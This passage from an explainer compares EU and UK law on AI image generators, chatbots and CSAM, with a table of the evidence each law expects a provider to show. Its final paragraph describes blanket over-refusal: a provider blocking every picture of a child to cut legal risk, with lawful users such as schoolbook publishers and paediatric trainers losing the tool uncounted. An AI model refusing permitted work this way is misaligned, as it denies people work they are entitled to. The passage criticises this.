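- If the chatbot searches the web, the provider must reduce the risk that users will find illegal material in its results.
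- If it produces pornography, the provider must use highly effective age checks.

A chatbot with none of these features can fall outside the Act even if it makes pictures, although a user who makes CSAM with it still commits a crime. Whether an app has a share button is a poor test of whether the Act should cover it, because the harm to the child in the picture doesn't depend on that.

### What each law requires a provider to show

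| Law | Main question for the authorities | Evidence a provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Is the tool meant for abuse, or does it lack adequate safeguards? | Tests showing that its safeguards work, and records of how it corrected misuse |
| EU scanning exemption | Did the service search messages only as the exemption allows? | Its purpose and methods, and from February 2027 its hits and errors |
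| UK offence for abusive models | Did someone make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed for CSAM? | None to begin with, since prosecutors must prove the case |
| UK Online Safety Act | Did a covered service assess and reduce the risk of illegal content? | A risk assessment and proportionate measures |

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to worry about abusive pictures that get past its safeguards, whereas under the EU's scanning exemption, a messaging service has to account for innocent messages that it flags. A company that runs both an image generator and a messaging app will need evidence about missed abuse for the generator and about false flags for the app.

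Neither law requires the provider of an image generator to publish how many lawful requests it refuses. A provider could reduce its legal risk by blocking every picture of a child, and official figures would not include the schoolbook publishers or paediatric trainers who lost the use of the tool.
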